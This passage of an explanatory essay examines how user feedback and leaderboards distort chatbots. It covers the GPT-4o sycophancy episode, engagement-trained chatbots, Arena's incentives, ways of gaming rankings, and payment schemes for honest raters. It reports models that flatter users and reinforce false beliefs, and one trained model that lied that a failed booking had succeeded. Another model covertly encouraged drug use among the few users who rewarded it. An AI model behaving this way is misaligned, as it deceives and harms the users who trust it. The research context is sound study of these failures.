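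*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. Four unnamed employees said that the winning version, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. In its own account, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but it doesn't say that return visits helped HH win.

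OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three unnamed employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review, but the employees' account suggests that OpenAI had a clearer warning than its post implies.

Restoring the previous version didn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the Times points out that these included the version the company had just restored.

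It may seem odd that test users liked a model that many people mocked two days after its release. One possible reason is that a test user sees only their own conversation. Praise for a business plan can seem deserved until other people post the praise they got for deliberately silly ones. (ChatGPT told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential.)

### How much weight it takes

A company that trains on several signals has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and −0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0 and 1.5. If w is the weight on thumbs, then

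honest total = 1 − 0.5w

flattering total = 1.5w

The totals are equal at w = 0.5, and the flattering answer has the higher total at any larger w. The last column of the table shows how often the ideal trained model would give each answer if it started out equally likely to give either and was trained with the weak penalty from the earlier examples (β = 0.1).

| Weight on thumbs | Honest total | Flattering total | Honest to flattering answers |
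|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 55 to 1 |
| 0.45 | 0.775 | 0.675 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.825 | 1 to 2.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1 to 55 |

A modest change in the weight can therefore turn a mostly honest chatbot into a mostly flattering one, even when users' opinions of both answers stay the same.

The company can also cross this threshold by lowering the weight on the main signal. If that weight is v instead of 1, the flattering answer wins once w is more than half of v. Suppose one team adds thumbs at a weight of 0.4, and the honest answer still wins by 0.2. Another team makes a change that reduces the main signal's weight to 0.75, and without thumbs, the honest answer wins by 0.75. Both changes pass when tested separately, but together they make the flattering answer win by 0.05. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation, although its post doesn't include the actual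 scores or weights.

In a real case from Meta, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for a reward model that predicted Love reactions. Each signal had its own set of prompts, so the weights didn't simply add up for a single answer as they do above. The researchers then gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

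| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot became more cheerful. It also learned to say goodbye, because users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a user typed gibberish. The Love reward model was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

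Han and colleagues considered the 0.1 weight a healthy balance. They suggested that future work count Love only when an answer is helpful enough. In the example above, a minimum score of 0.5 on the main signal would rule out the flattering answer regardless of the weight on thumbs.

### Chatbots trained on engagement

Some companies have used engagement as the reward. Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on its users' behavior. Depending on the version, a reply counted as good if the user kept talking afterwards, didn't ask for a replacement, or gave it a high star rating. The chatbot then wrote several replies to each message and sent the one with the highest score.

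This made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. The gain in conversation length was still growing at 24 million training examples. Longer conversations are a reasonable measure of success for an entertainment app, but Irvine and colleagues didn't test whether users were better off. The same reward would be harder to defend in a chatbot that people ask about their health or marriage.

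In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what could go wrong when a chatbot is trained on user feedback. They trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by AI models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it for themselves, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

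In another setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. The researchers made only 2% of these users likely to reward encouragement to give in. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have pleased 2% of users and annoyed 98%, but descriptions of the users helped the chatbot tell them apart, so it could earn high ratings from both groups. A company looking at the average rating would have little reason to suspect a problem.

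Adding safety data to the training mix didn't help much, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. When another AI model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not that it has done so in a commercial product, where users and their ratings are more varied than in the simulation.

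### Whether feedback is the cause

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma and others, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, as finding that both people and reward models often prefer well-written sycophantic answers. Williams and colleagues also cite the 2023 paper for the point that people may reward answers that support their existing views.

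Yang and colleagues doubt that this preference explains most of the sycophancy in today's models. They tested three families of open models at each stage of training on three measures: whether a model agrees with the user's opinions, validates the user when giving advice, or abandons a correct answer when the user objects. After the models had learned from example answers but before any preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

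This is good evidence against blaming preference labels for all sycophancy. It doesn't rule out user feedback as a cause in the GPT-4o case, because these models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters and went through standard preference training, not training on reactions from a commercial product. The example answers may also reflect earlier preferences. OpenAI, for instance, says existing models write some of its examples, and those models may have learned to flatter from earlier feedback. Researchers also disagree about whether sycophancy appears before models are trained on example answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that early evidence of sycophancy in models trained only to predict text wasn't replicated in OpenAI's models of that kind.

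If Yang and colleagues are right, more of the responsibility moves from users to developers, who choose the example answers. Developers also benefit when a sycophantic chatbot gets more use.

### Approval now and endorsement later

A company could reply that users' choices are their preferences and that it should not overrule them. An adult who wants comfort before a presentation may know that the blunt answer is available. When OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. Some of them were deeply attached to it and said the newer model didn't understand them the same way.

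Experiments give this reply some support. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most objective, so many of them seem to have known what they were choosing.

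In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, those assigned a sycophantic chatbot kept rating its conversations as more helpful than people assigned a neutral one did. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they didn't spend less time with other people. A company that asked users only about the chatbot would have missed the difference in satisfaction.

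Other users don't realize they are choosing sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disagreed with them. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's quality higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. These ratings came only from the participants, not from the people they were in conflict with. Participants often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

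In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to examine more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal decisions received a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that users had already acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. However, approval stayed above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs.

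These observational data come only from people who chose to give feedback, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Severe cases were also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, distorted beliefs were the most common severe risk and appeared in fewer than one in 1,000.

OpenAI has promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Asking users again a month later could reveal that they regret a message, but it would not reveal a false belief they still hold. Return visits are even weaker evidence of endorsement. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that users return because ChatGPT is useful, which must often be true. But a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who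 were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, a company that measured satisfaction by retention would count them as satisfied.

### What has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before launches and let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B results were good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and a choice of personalities. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025 and was less validating. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it could miss harmful patterns in long conversations.

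Some users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon faced commercial pressure again. According to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 and wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, the Wall Street Journal described a memo in which Altman called for "better use of user signals" to boost ChatGPT. According to the Journal, Altman thought OpenAI had mitigated the worst effects of using those signals.

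The next updates, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, had warmer personalities. According to The Information, OpenAI's leaders told investors in 2026 that these updates had helped growth recover, though the leaders also credited better performance on work tasks. A warmer tone isn't necessarily sycophantic, since a chatbot can deliver an unwelcome answer kindly. But the episode gave OpenAI a commercial reason to make its models warmer and no similar reason to make them more willing to disagree.

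Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022 and has since checked whether its training would correct for users' tendency to give better ratings to answers that take over their judgment. Sharma and colleagues had a Claude model write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit this behavior. They then used a reward model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best answer to each prompt. The chosen answers took over the user's judgment about as often as answers picked at random, so the reward model neither favored the behavior, as users' raw thumbs ratings did, nor discouraged it.

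Chatbots are learning more about each user. In May 2026, OpenAI made ChatGPT's default model draw more on past chats, uploaded files and connected Gmail accounts, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Users can see and delete some of what the chatbot remembers. Memory can make answers more useful, but OpenAI found in 2025 that it sometimes made sycophancy worse. Memory could also supply the kind of clues that Williams and colleagues' chatbot used to find the 2% of users who would reward bad advice.

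## Public leaderboards funded by the companies they rank

Public leaderboards publish their results, whereas companies rarely share the feedback they collect from their own users for training. Buyers, investors and labs treat a high rank as a sign of quality, so labs have a strong reason to win votes, including from people who will never use their products.

The best-known leaderboard is Arena, also known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors choose between anonymous answers, and Arena uses their votes to calculate a Bradley–Terry score for each model. The scale resembles that of chess ratings, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons. Visitors had cast 82 million votes by June 2026, according to Sacra.

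### How Arena makes money

Arena doesn't charge visitors to vote. In September 2025, it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that uses their votes to give labs and other companies a detailed analysis of how models perform. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that the service's annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026. It had been $30 million in January. In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

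The Information named OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as Arena customers in January 2026. Arena ranks models from all four, so it has the same conflict of interest as Moody's and S&P, which charge the issuers whose debt they rate.

Arena also has a commercial reason to be fair. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026), a summary of an interview with co-founder Anastasios Angelopoulos, presents independence from the labs as the company's main protection against competitors. In its October funding announcement, which IT之家 quotes in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena said the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and that it was taking on this role. If Arena were caught selling places on the leaderboard, it would lose much of what its customers pay for. This incentive gives less protection against rules that help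 large labs without anyone buying a place.

### What researchers found in 2025

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined such rules using data on two million comparisons of 243 models from 42 developers. Most of its authors worked at Cohere, a lab whose models Arena ranks, so they too had an interest in the outcome.

Labs can test unreleased models on Arena under code names before choosing which one to release. From January to March 2025, the researchers collected comparisons from the site and identified the hidden models by asking each one who had made it. They found 27 from Meta, or 43 including those on the leaderboard for models that read images. Google had 10, the small lab Reka had one and universities had none. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them. Meta's lead may also not be typical, since it was preparing to release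 Llama 4 at the time.

Arena showed some labs' models much more often than others. On their busiest days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of comparisons, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. More comparisons make a model's score more precise and give its developer more data, since a lab that runs its own model sees every question visitors send to the model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Together, 83 models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, received about 30%.

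Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 models without announcing it, besides the 47 it listed as retired. 88% of open-weight models had become inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. The difference is modest, but removing a model can affect its rank even if Arena keeps its old votes, because visitors' questions change. Questions in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, and a retired model that was good at Russian would have had little chance to benefit. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through such a change altered the order of the others.

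To find out how useful Arena data is, the researchers trained three versions of a small model with the same total amount of training. They tested each version on 500 difficult questions from Arena users, and GPT-4o judged its answers against those of a small Llama model.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena questions | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
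| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate more than doubled, while its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge hardly changed. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that models can adapt to Arena without improving more broadly. Arena's questions do recur, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. But practice at conversation wouldn't necessarily raise a multiple-choice score, so the model may have become better at answering questions in general and not just Arena's.

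### Picking the luckiest of many models

Private testing can raise a lab's score even when none of its test models is better than the others. Suppose a lab tests 27 equally good models and each receives 2,000 votes. They answer different questions for different voters, so their scores vary by luck. The usual size of this random variation, the standard error, is about

(400 / ln 10) × 2 / √2,000 ≈ 8 points

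if the models win about half their comparisons. The best of 27 such scores is on average two standard errors above the true level, or about 16 points. If the lab publishes only that score, it gains 16 points without having improved anything.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Arena's top model would beat the one in 20th place only 58% of the time. This corresponds to a gap of about 56 points. If the 20 models were evenly spaced, a gain of 16 points would move a model up about five places.

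Singh and colleagues tested this on Arena itself by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two versions of a larger model that had done about equally well in Cohere's own tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

The paper is less reliable on the size of the effect. In one place it reports that testing 10 variants raises the best score in a simulation by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. More variants can't produce a smaller gain unless something else in the simulation changed.

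### Arena's reply

LMArena disputes several of these findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The company says the 100-point figure came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen amount of random variation. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above would give a similar result, so LMArena seems to be right that the paper overstated the effect.

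Arena also argues that the gain soon disappears because new visitors keep voting after a model's release. The next table shows how fast the gain would disappear if each private test used 2,000 votes and Arena combined them with the votes cast after release.

| Models tested privately | Gain at release | After 2,000 fresh votes | After 18,000 fresh votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 points | 2.2 | 0.4 |
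| 10 | 12.0 points | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| 27 | 15.5 points | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 17.5 points | 8.7 | 1.7 |

New votes remove the gain from luck, but that gain is largest at release, when journalists and customers pay the most attention. If Arena used only votes cast after release, the gain would be zero from the start. Hays and colleagues make the same point.

As a partial remedy, Arena promised to mark a released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes if the lab tested more than 10 models in parallel. Under the assumptions in the table, half the gain would remain when Arena removed the label. Arena would not label the score at all if the lab tested exactly 10 models.

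Arena replies that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so their scores were consistent with equal quality. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the paper's objection that a lab can choose the higher of two scores that differ only by luck.

Arena also denies favoring large labs. It says that any developer may test as many models as its capacity allows, that it published its testing rules in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as labs such as OpenAI or xAI. However, Arena said it would revise its policy to state explicitly that developers may test several variants. The old policy didn't spell this out, so a small lab could reasonably have missed that it was allowed.

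Arena also says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and large labs tend to have several of them. It disputes the claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, because the calculation left out open-weight models such as Llama. Arena puts the figure at 40.9% with these included. It also points out that the training experiment used an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, not Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues chose that test because its rankings closely match Arena's, but that match was measured across existing models, and a model trained on Arena data might gain less with real voters.

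Part of the gain comes from real differences between the models, and fresh votes can't remove that part. If the 27 models also varied in how much voters liked them, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner would score about 25 points above the average, and about 16 of those points would be real. Arena considers this a benefit because private testing helps labs find their best model. Whether users benefit depends on whether voters reward the qualities that users need.

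### Whether the rules favor paying clients

The rules that Singh and colleagues examined gave large labs more data and more chances to pick a lucky score. These advantages aren't evidence that Arena rewards customers for paying, because the study's data end in April 2025, five months before Arena launched its paid evaluation service. Showing strong models more often is also a sensible way to keep visitors interested, even if nobody pays.

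According to Sacra, revenue from Arena's paid service rises with the number of evaluation campaigns, comparisons and votes its customers use. Singh and colleagues had recommended a strict limit on private variants and a ban on withdrawing scores. If private tests count toward a customer's bill, that limit would now cost Arena money. Arena could therefore profit from looser rules on private testing, which help its largest customers, even if it doesn't change any votes.

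In October 2026, Arena added a ranking of how well models' behavior matches what people want. The ranking is based on whether a model does things the user didn't ask for, attributes facts to the wrong source or falsely reports finishing a task. IT之家 reports that several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. OpenAI is a customer of Arena, but its good result is not evidence of favoritism, because its models may have behaved better.

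An outsider checking for favoritism would need to know which developers pay Arena, how many models each has tested privately and how often Arena shows each model. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the testing and display figures, perhaps every quarter. If Arena also published a list of its clients, outsiders could compare how it treats paying and non-paying labs.

### Entering several copies of a model

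A lab can also gain from luck without private testing, by publicly entering several nearly identical models. If ten labs each enter one equally good model, each lab has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, there are 14 models and that lab's chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

Hays and colleagues simulated this using Arena's scores from January 1, 2026. They assumed that voters follow the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly and that Arena's scores are exactly right. Even so, a single extra copy raised some models by seven places or more. The gains were larger on specialized leaderboards, such as the one for coding, where voters had compared each pair of models fewer times.

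Under one proposal, each lab would rank its own models before the results are known, and no model could score higher than one its lab ranked above it. Suppose a lab enters two copies of the same model and ranks the first above the second. If the first scores 1,500 and the second 1,510, the second's score is lowered to 1,500. If the first scores 1,510 and the second 1,500, both scores stand. The lab therefore benefits from good luck only when it happens to the copy it ranked first, so its top score is the same as if it had entered only that copy.

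The rule makes the scores more accurate if labs rank their models correctly. But a lab may not know the right order, or may misreport it to protect a model competing on a separate leaderboard. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the cap only when two models' margins of error overlap, so that a wrong ranking can't override clear evidence from voters.

Small gains matter more as the competition gets closer. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analyzed Arena scores for 422 models. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-placed model shrank by 53%, the gap to 20th place by 61%, and the gap to 50th place by 66%. Labs improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. Each extra 10 points behind the best rival was associated with about 5 more points of improvement in the next release.

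This convergence could be a sign that labs are all optimizing for the same leaderboard, but Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused it, and it could also come from labs learning the same techniques. The models also haven't become interchangeable. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in coding and mathematics, unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

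### How two votes can change first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough to move one version of GPT-4 ahead of another and into first place.

The runner-up had lost both of those comparisons to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have unusually large effects because, when the Bradley–Terry formula is fitted, each vote pulls a model's score by the difference between the actual and predicted results. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up by 0.05 units and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, or 19 times as much.

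The researchers deliberately chose the most influential votes, so the result doesn't mean that losing any two votes would change the leader. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that changing votes at random barely affected the overall ranking. It also found that putting one model above another by more than their margins of error took, on average, about 13 times as many targeted changes. First place is easy to change whenever two competitors are nearly equal, including in basketball, where 17 of 109,892 games were enough to change the top team.

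MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert judges, was much more stable. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that Arena could become more stable by asking voters how confident they are and by filtering out questions that don't help distinguish models. Readers can more simply treat models with overlapping margins of error as tied. Arena publishes the margins, but Hays and colleagues note that its ranks still don't allow ties.

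### Deliberate manipulation

Someone who wanted to cheat could exploit the same weaknesses, which Bradley–Terry scores share with the Borda count. Fleisig and colleagues tested three ways to do this on about 100,000 published Arena votes: voting dishonestly, asking questions that suit a particular model, and entering other models that hurt its rivals. Each could raise some models by 15 to 20 places. Combining favorable questions with extra models raised one model by 45 places.

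The largest gains required adding many votes, up to about 10% of the total, but moving up two or three places usually took less than 2%. The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number already cast. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so 2% would be over 100,000. Smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are easier to manipulate. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't test this on the live site, so they couldn't measure how much of it Arena's existing protections, such as bot detection and limits on repeat voting, would stop.

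Leaderboard operators could guard against manipulation by requiring voters to log in, looking for people whose votes consistently help one model, giving equal weight to different kinds of questions, and limiting the number of similar models. Fleisig and colleagues tested a formula that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. It reduced the largest gain from entering extra models from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.7 places to 2.8.

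None of these studies found that a lab had rigged votes. The evidence that labs take advantage of the rules is much stronger for private testing. Meta tested 27 models privately, which is hard to explain as a single routine check before release. But testing many candidates isn't necessarily dishonest, since developers often have to choose between versions with different strengths. It becomes misleading when a lab announces the winning score without saying how many versions it tested.

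### Long answers and style control

Even a fair contest would show only what voters like. Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold text raise an answer's chance of winning on Arena. Voters are unpaid and nobody checks their work, so they have little reason to verify claims, and an answer can win by looking thorough. Some voters may also find organized answers more useful, which is a legitimate preference.

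Arena tries to separate style from substance with an adjustment called style control, which adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + g × s)))

Here, s measures how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is, and g is the effect of that difference on voters. Voters compare the same two models many times, and the models' answers vary in length. If each model wins more often when its answer is longer, the formula assigns that part of its success to g rather than to the model's score.

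If model A beats model B 60% of the time, the gap between their scores is 0.41 before Arena converts it to its own scale. If style accounts for 0.25 of that 0.41, leaving 0.16, A would be expected to win only 54% of comparisons between answers in the same style.

This adjustment makes padding less effective, but it corrects only for features that Arena measures. If it covers length and formatting, a confident tone or flattery can still raise a model's score. It can also overcorrect. A model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful information may lose credit for that information.

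Surge AI argues that no adjustment can fix votes from people who barely read the answers. The company reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer included the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. Surge also criticizes a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it says Meta tuned for the leaderboard. When asked the time, the model produced bullet points, bold text and emojis without answering.

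Surge sells ratings from paid, supervised workers, so it benefits if labs lose faith in free votes. Its 52% disagreement rate is also hard to interpret. Someone who voted by flipping a coin would disagree with Surge about half the time, so the figure would mean that Arena's voters were no better than chance. That could be true of close or misleading comparisons, but probably not of Arena as a whole, where strong models consistently beat much weaker ones. The result depends heavily on how Surge chose the votes and counted ties. The cake pan example is better evidence because anyone can check the arithmetic, but a few examples can't show how often such mistakes happen.

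Usage data gives Arena's rankings some support. Raman and colleagues compared Arena's scores with usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader accounted for 70% of the text processed there. However, a high rank may itself attract customers, and many models fall within that 150-point range, so this doesn't show that Arena orders the best ones correctly.

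The questions people ask on Arena also differ from those many customers need a model to answer. Many visitors are software developers, and Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A company choosing a model to review contracts would learn little from one model's narrow lead on such questions.

Arena's votes are reasonable evidence of which models people like in short conversations, especially when the gap between models is large. They are much weaker evidence of accuracy, since a voter who doesn't know the answer may choose the response that sounds right. Arena has started measuring factuality separately, which could help if its checks don't depend on the same voters' impressions.

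## Payment rules and audits meant to recover honest judgments

Many of the distortions described so far arise because people earn money for something other than honest judgment. Researchers have designed payments that make honesty the best choice for raters, and voting rules that leave them little to gain from lying. Other reforms change the incentives of whoever collects the judgments, and the best evidence for these reforms comes from pollution auditors in India.

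### Paying raters to admit uncertainty

Raters who are paid per label have no financial reason to skip a question they can't answer. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule that gives them a reason. Raters can answer each question or choose "I'm not sure", and their pay depends on a few hidden gold questions, whose answers are already known. In the simplest version, there are three gold questions, and the reward starts at 10 cents and doubles with each one answered correctly. A wrong answer to any of them cuts the reward to zero, while skipping one leaves it unchanged.

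Doubling the reward makes answering worthwhile only when a rater is more than 50% sure. That doesn't help with a choice between two answers, because even a guess is right half the time. The company can raise the threshold to any level T by multiplying the reward by 1/T instead of 2. If T is 75%, a reward that starts at 27 cents rises to 36, 48 and then 64 cents. A rater who is 90% sure increases the expected reward by 20% by answering (0.9 × 4/3 = 1.2). One who is 60% sure would reduce it by 20%, and does better to skip.

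It seems harsh to take everything away for one mistake, but Shah and Zhou prove that no gentler rule meets two conditions. Raters must gain from answering exactly when their confidence is above T, and someone whose attempted gold answers are all wrong must get only the minimum payment, taken here as zero. A rater whose confidence is exactly T should be indifferent between answering and skipping, so

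payment for skipping = T × payment if right + (1 − T) × payment if wrong

Suppose a rater gets one gold question wrong and skips the only other one. The payment is zero, because the only attempted answer was wrong. Payments can't be negative, so both terms on the right must also be zero. The rater would therefore be paid nothing even after answering the other question correctly. The same argument applies to any number of gold questions.

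The rule also discourages guessing. In the 64-cent version, someone who guesses on all three gold questions earns 8 cents on average, while someone who skips all three earns 27 cents. If the company paid for each gold question separately, with the same threshold and maximum, the guesser would average 32 cents.

Shah and Zhou tested their payments on nine Mechanical Turk tasks, such as labeling images and transcribing speech, with 35 workers for each task and payment method. Workers who could skip made fewer errors on the questions they attempted. In most comparisons, their majority votes were also more accurate, often with half the errors or fewer, and the total cost was similar or lower. The comparison group couldn't skip, though, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the payment from the effect of being able to skip. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary because workers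 had little time to learn the rules.

The method needs gold questions with one correct answer and raters who know how sure they are. It would probably help with cardiology questions if raters without medical training recognized their limits. It would help less with the confident falsehoods in Hosking's experiment, because many crowdworkers didn't notice them. A sincere rater who disagreed with the answer key on a question of tone would lose the whole reward.

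### Subtracting the agreement that takes no effort

Peer prediction avoids answer keys by scoring raters against one another. Paying for simple agreement fails because raters can agree without reading anything. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, propose subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by habit:

payment = agreement on a shared item − agreement expected from other items

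The first term is 1 if the two raters match and 0 if they don't. The second is their expected agreement, which the company calculates from separate items that each rater judged without the other. If one rater chose answer A on a share a₁ of their items and the other on a share a₂ of theirs, the expected agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Two raters who always choose A match every time, so the first term is 1. Their expected agreement is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Raters who flip coins also earn zero on average.

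The rule reverses the result of the earlier example in which agreement pay punished an expert. There, the longer answer, A, was better on 80% of items, ordinary raters' impressions were right 60% of the time and experts' 90%. If everyone reports their own impression of each item, the average payments are as follows:

| Pair of raters | Agreement | Expected agreement | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
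| Two who always choose A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Two ordinary raters | 52% | 50.7% | 0.013 |
| An ordinary rater and an expert | 58% | 52.9% | 0.051 |
| Two experts | 82% | 61.5% | 0.205 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium under this rule, and that no other equilibrium pays raters more. The rule needs only a few raters per item. Everyone choosing A is still an equilibrium, since an expert who answers honestly while the others always choose A also earns zero. But if there is even a small chance that a trusted, honest rater has judged each item, careful, honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium.

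The average gain from careful work is small compared with the luck involved. Suppose an ordinary rater needs 5 cents to justify the effort of a careful judgment. If the other rater is ordinary too, the company has to multiply the payments by about $3.90 to make that effort worthwhile. Each comparison then becomes a gamble of nearly $2 either way for an average gain of 5 cents. The company can add a fixed sum so that nobody ends up owing money, but many raters would still dislike the gamble.

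A more serious problem is that raters can rely on the same clue, one that takes no effort to see. If the company records only "left" or "right", two raters who always pick the longer answer can defeat this rule as easily as they can defeat the chance-corrected statistic described earlier. They match every time and earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while two honest experts earn 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. The proof doesn't cover this case, because in Dasgupta and Ghosh's model a rater who makes no effort learns nothing about the item. Recording choices as "longer" or "shorter" would remove the reward for this shortcut, but raters could switch to another, such as choosing the answer with a list.

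The rule also assumes that each item has a correct answer. If the company records choices as "warm" or "blunt", and 70% of raters sincerely prefer the warm response in every pair while the other 30% prefer the blunt one, every rater earns zero, as would people who always chose "warm" without reading.

### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

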